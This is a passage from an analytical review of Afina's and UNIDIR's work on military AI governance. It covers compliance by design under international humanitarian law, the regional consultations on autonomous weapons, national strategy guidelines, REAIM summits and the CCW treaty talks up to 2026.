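This separation is hard to maintain. She cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans development as well as use, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which has told states to consider the right to life when they study and develop weapons. The exclusion also weakens her later conclusion that the case against systems that target people is mostly moral and philosophical, not legal, because she reaches it without testing the legal argument based on the Martens Clause, which is part of IHL. Her conclusion may still be right,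 since lawyers disagree about whether the clause could outlaw a weapon by itself.

### Whether software can apply legal rules

In recent work, Sari raises a different doubt about compliance by design. He divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the particular person or object. The last step is difficult when a commander sends an autonomous weapon to look for a type of vehicle, because nobody yet knows which vehicle it will find. The ICRC suggests the operator must finish verification before launch, but Sari argues this is impossible. Careful design can make a weapon better at matching vehicles to a description, but it cannot establish in advance that a particular vehicle will be a lawful target.

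Putting rules into software may also change them. Vestner (2025), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, argues that AI will make some of the vaguer parts of distinction, proportionality and precautions more mechanical and objective. For example, IHL sets no number of civilian deaths that counts as "excessive". A developer who gave the software a number would be making a legal choice as well as a technical one. But reviewers could inspect and debate that number more easily than a commander's intuition.

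Private companies may make many of these choices. *Designing compliance* (2025), an outline of a Swedish Defence University doctoral project due to run until 2029, raises the possibility that the companies' algorithms will affect what the main targeting rules mean in practice. Afina wants technical benchmarks for rules such as distinction, so her approach also depends on who sets the benchmarks.

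### Questions left open

Procurement is one of the hardest practical questions. Afina notes that most states depend heavily on outside suppliers for military AI. She expects these states to demand accurate data, but a small state may lack the experts to check it or the bargaining power to get access to it. On a possible duty to collect more battlefield data, she says expectations should reflect each state's resources, and that human rights law, including the right to privacy, still matters. It remains unclear how far a lack of resources could excuse a state that buys a system it cannot properly examine.

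States also disagree about whom they may target. In conflicts with armed groups, the ICRC looks for a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in the fighting, while some states treat membership of the group as enough. A group's cook could be a lawful target under the membership view but not under the ICRC's. Afina deliberately leaves this choice to the states and organisations concerned. A state that bought targeting software from an ally would need to know which view the software's developers had followed.

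## Work at UNIDIR on the governance of military AI

UNIDIR informs governments and brings them together, and they decide what to do with the results. It has no vote at the UN and cannot make law. In December 2024, for example, the UN General Assembly asked states and others for their views on AI in the military domain in resolution 79/239. *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) offered states background and suggested reading for preparing their submissions. UNIDIR also made a submission, in which Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) discuss what "the military domain" means, survey how armed forces use AI and propose a ten-step road map for governing it. The Secretary-General then published a first report on the subject and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm institute. UNIDIR's influence is hard to isolate because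 many others could also submit views.

Afina is responsible for UNIDIR's work on AI with different regions and sectors. She does this within the Security and Technology Programme, which governments and Microsoft fund through voluntary contributions. She also co-leads the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which UNIDIR runs with Microsoft. In 2026, UNIDIR chose her to moderate a briefing before the launch of its new centre on AI, peace and security, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy*.

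RAISE first met in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024 and identified six priorities: knowledge and capacity-building, trust-building, the human element, data practices, life cycle management, and destabilisation. Afina and Persi Paoli set these out in UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), where they also call for a neutral platform where governments, companies and researchers can meet. RAISE is such a platform, so they are partly arguing for UNIDIR's own project. Microsoft's role gives diplomats access to technical expertise, but the company also has a commercial interest in the rules.

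### Four consultations on autonomous weapons

Between November 2024 and March 2025, UNIDIR consulted officials and scholars on how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems. Afina's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports on meetings in The Hague for Western Europe and North America, Brasília for Latin America and the Caribbean, Pretoria for Africa, and Singapore for the Asia-Pacific. Most participants were government experts in law, policy and defence. They met in person under the Chatham House Rule, and UNIDIR interviewed selected representatives separately. The United Kingdom funded the report. Officials from 16 countries attended the Singapore meeting, according to RSIS's *Asia-Pacific Consultation on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

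At each meeting, participants worked through a fictional scenario, discussed the law that applies before, during and after an attack, and considered what kind of document might clarify that law, with the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare as one model. Afina groups the practical measures participants suggested by the same three stages.

| Stage | Main legal duties | Examples of measures discussed |
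|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Review new weapons; respect and ensure respect for IHL | Write IHL requirements into tenders and contracts; record the assumptions behind each legal review |
| During an attack, including its planning | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Compare other weapons, tactics and times; limit where and how long the weapon operates; keep a way to cancel |
| After an attack | Investigate suspected violations | Keep records of who authorised what; suspend the weapon until the investigation ends |

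The stages overlap because, if a weapon keeps learning from use, a check after one attack is also a check before the next. Participants also discussed when an attack begins. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence", and many participants thought this covered activating and launching an autonomous weapon as well as firing at a target. On that view, the duty of distinction already applies while the weapon is searching for a target.

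Participants broadly agreed that IHL is central, whether or not they wanted a treaty. They considered legal reviews important, although many states said they lacked the money, staff or technical knowledge to carry them out well. They also agreed that legality depends on where a weapon is used as well as on its features, since the same explosive has different consequences in a city and in open country.

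Views differed on whether lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are inherently unlawful. Some thought that nobody could use them in compliance with international humanitarian law, and many of these also thought it wrong to delegate killing to a machine. Others thought legality depended on the circumstances and that existing law was sufficient. A third group wanted a treaty to reaffirm existing bans, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons, but thought some LAWS might help armed forces comply with the law.

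Participants were similarly divided over accountability. Some argued that a weapon with no human oversight creates a new problem, which a treaty could solve by preventing the weapon's use. Others replied that responsibility rests with whoever decides to deploy the weapon, knowing its features and risks. Participants also disagreed about how much weight to give human rights law. Some of the disagreements were between agencies of the same government.

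Afina's most useful finding is that states were more comfortable discussing how to implement IHL than how to interpret it. Even supporters of a ban wanted practical measures, as long as these did not weaken the case for a treaty. Focusing on implementation lets diplomats make progress, but the disagreements about interpretation may return later. In some regions, for instance, herders carry guns to protect their livestock. An engineer can add armed herders to the training data, but someone must still decide what behaviour would make one a direct participant in hostilities.

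Participants in all four meetings also had little or nothing to say about how Article 58 of Additional Protocol I applies to LAWS. The article requires parties to protect civilians under their own control from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military objectives out of densely populated areas.

Afina concludes that governments face a trade-off between a general document that many states will support and a detailed one that fewer will accept. She sees room for a compromise and notes that many states want to pursue both. She also recommends more scenario exercises and regional meetings, legal training for technologists, and technical training for lawyers and policymakers. Governments must still settle what a commander needs to know about a system before using it, and whether to discuss LAWS separately from other military AI. The boundary between the two is unclear in practice,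 and not all LAWS use AI.

Consultations of this kind are good for finding arguments, practical obstacles and gaps, but they cannot show how common a view is. Afina refers to "many" participants or "a number of" states without giving counts, and the Chatham House Rule prevents her from naming them. Despite the report's title, she rarely attributes a position to a particular region. None of the four meetings was for the Middle East or Eastern Europe, so the report offers little evidence of whether Russia, for example, would accept a compromise.

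### Guidelines for national strategies

Few national AI strategies say much about security or defence. Afina drafted UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) to help governments fill this gap. She reviewed existing strategies and drew on four focus groups with officials from all five UN regional groupings, a consultation with companies, academics and civil society, and separate conversations with experts.

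The first part of the guidelines covers procedure. Under it, a government should set measurable objectives, make one agency responsible for coordination, consult outside experts, and establish ways to monitor and revise the strategy. The second part covers subjects such as data, procurement, law and ethics. It carries over several concerns from Afina's thesis, including proxy data, black boxes and misleading accuracy rates.

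For example, a coastal state might want to use drones to find pirate boats. Its navy, police and coastguard might all claim the task, so the government would first decide who is responsible and which laws apply. Before buying the drones, it would test the software on footage of its own waters. The guidelines say that testing data should be separate from training data and that governments should control developers' access to it, so that a supplier cannot tune a system to pass. Officials would also set rules for proxies, the indirect signs used to identify pirates. The software might treat an unusual route as a sign of piracy, for instance, when a fishing crew had chosen it to avoid a storm. The government could then publish its general policy and keep sensitive details classified.

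The guidelines have just over 100 numbered topics, which could overwhelm a small ministry. Afina partly anticipates this by telling governments to treat a strategy as a first step and improve it through use. UNIDIR has asked for comments on the text and was still calling it a draft in 2026.

Afina and Grand-Clément argue in *Bytes and Battles* that discussions of responsible military AI should include data governance, meaning the rules for collecting, storing, sharing and using data. They wrote the paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. The national guidelines include the practical suggestion that governments keep a repository of training data they have checked against legal, ethical and technical standards.

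### REAIM and the Global Commission

Afina also reports on the consultations that governments use to prepare the REAIM summits. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) covers the first series, which took place in 2024 in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. Afina attended all five meetings of the second series, which took place in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, with some participants joining online.

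In her report *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina (2026) found that governments had moved from exploring principles to asking how to apply them. Several had developed or revised national strategies since 2024. They worried about armed groups acquiring AI and about escalation between nuclear-armed states. In Latin America and the Caribbean, discussion extended to policing, border security and organised crime.

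Each 2025 meeting included a tabletop exercise in which participants worked through buying and using military AI in a fictional scenario. They prioritised the assurances a buyer should seek for electronic warfare equipment, swarms of surveillance drones and decision support systems. A defence ministry could use the results to prepare questions for a supplier, such as how the interface presents uncertain information and what records the system keeps for an investigation. The exercises showed which assurances participants considered important but did not test whether those assurances prevent accidents.

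Afina recommends practical tools for applying principles, more structured engagement with industry, and help for states with less expertise. She also wants REAIM to adopt a clear long-term strategy that does not compete with the UN, where many states prefer to negotiate.

UNIDIR added the tabletop exercise because participants in the 2024 consultations had recommended one. By Afina's account, South Korea also drew on those consultations for the Blueprint for Action, the 2024 summit's final document. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) called for capacity-building and for putting the earlier principles into practice. Both points match Afina's report. However, she was summarising what governments had said at meetings the summit's organisers had convened, so the match shows that the consultations were useful to the organisers but is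 little evidence of her personal influence.

Afina belongs to the Expert Advisory Group of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the first REAIM summit in 2023. In a policy note for the commission, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) argue that governments should begin with the tools they already have for military technology, from treaties and export controls to non-binding guidelines. The commission issued its strategic guidance, *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), in September 2025. As its title indicates, the report favours building responsibility into military AI from the design stage, an approach close to Afina's compliance by design.

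### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

The main UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The General Assembly decides by vote, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. In 2023, 152 states supported its first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states supported another in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October 2026.

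This support did not produce treaty negotiations. The CCW's members met in November 2026 to consider a plan to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia then rejected the word "negotiate". Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain unsettled (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The CCW's 128 members will continue talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

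The UN discusses other military AI separately. Governments met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the informal exchanges that the General Assembly had agreed to hold. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum, but warns that major powers are reluctant to make rules together.

One criticism of guidelines and summits such as REAIM is that they let governments appear responsible while delaying binding rules. Delay matters because armed forces already use autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that they have generally used these weapons against targets such as radars and warships, away from civilians, but warns that these limits are loosening. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Afina warned in 2022 about compliance washing,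 and a government could use voluntary guidelines for this.

UNIDIR replies that voluntary initiatives help prepare for UN action. It describes REAIM and a similar US-led declaration as "incubators for policy action" that drew attention to military AI before resolution 79/239. This is plausible, but the resolution called for views and discussion, so its adoption is not evidence that voluntary initiatives lead to binding rules.

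The November talks partly support the reply, since Russia used the consensus rule to block negotiations and could have done so without REAIM. The talks do not show whether voluntary guidance makes other governments less willing to press for a treaty, perhaps outside the CCW. Even a treaty on LAWS would probably leave out decision support systems, so governments would still need another way to apply IHL to much of the software Afina studies.
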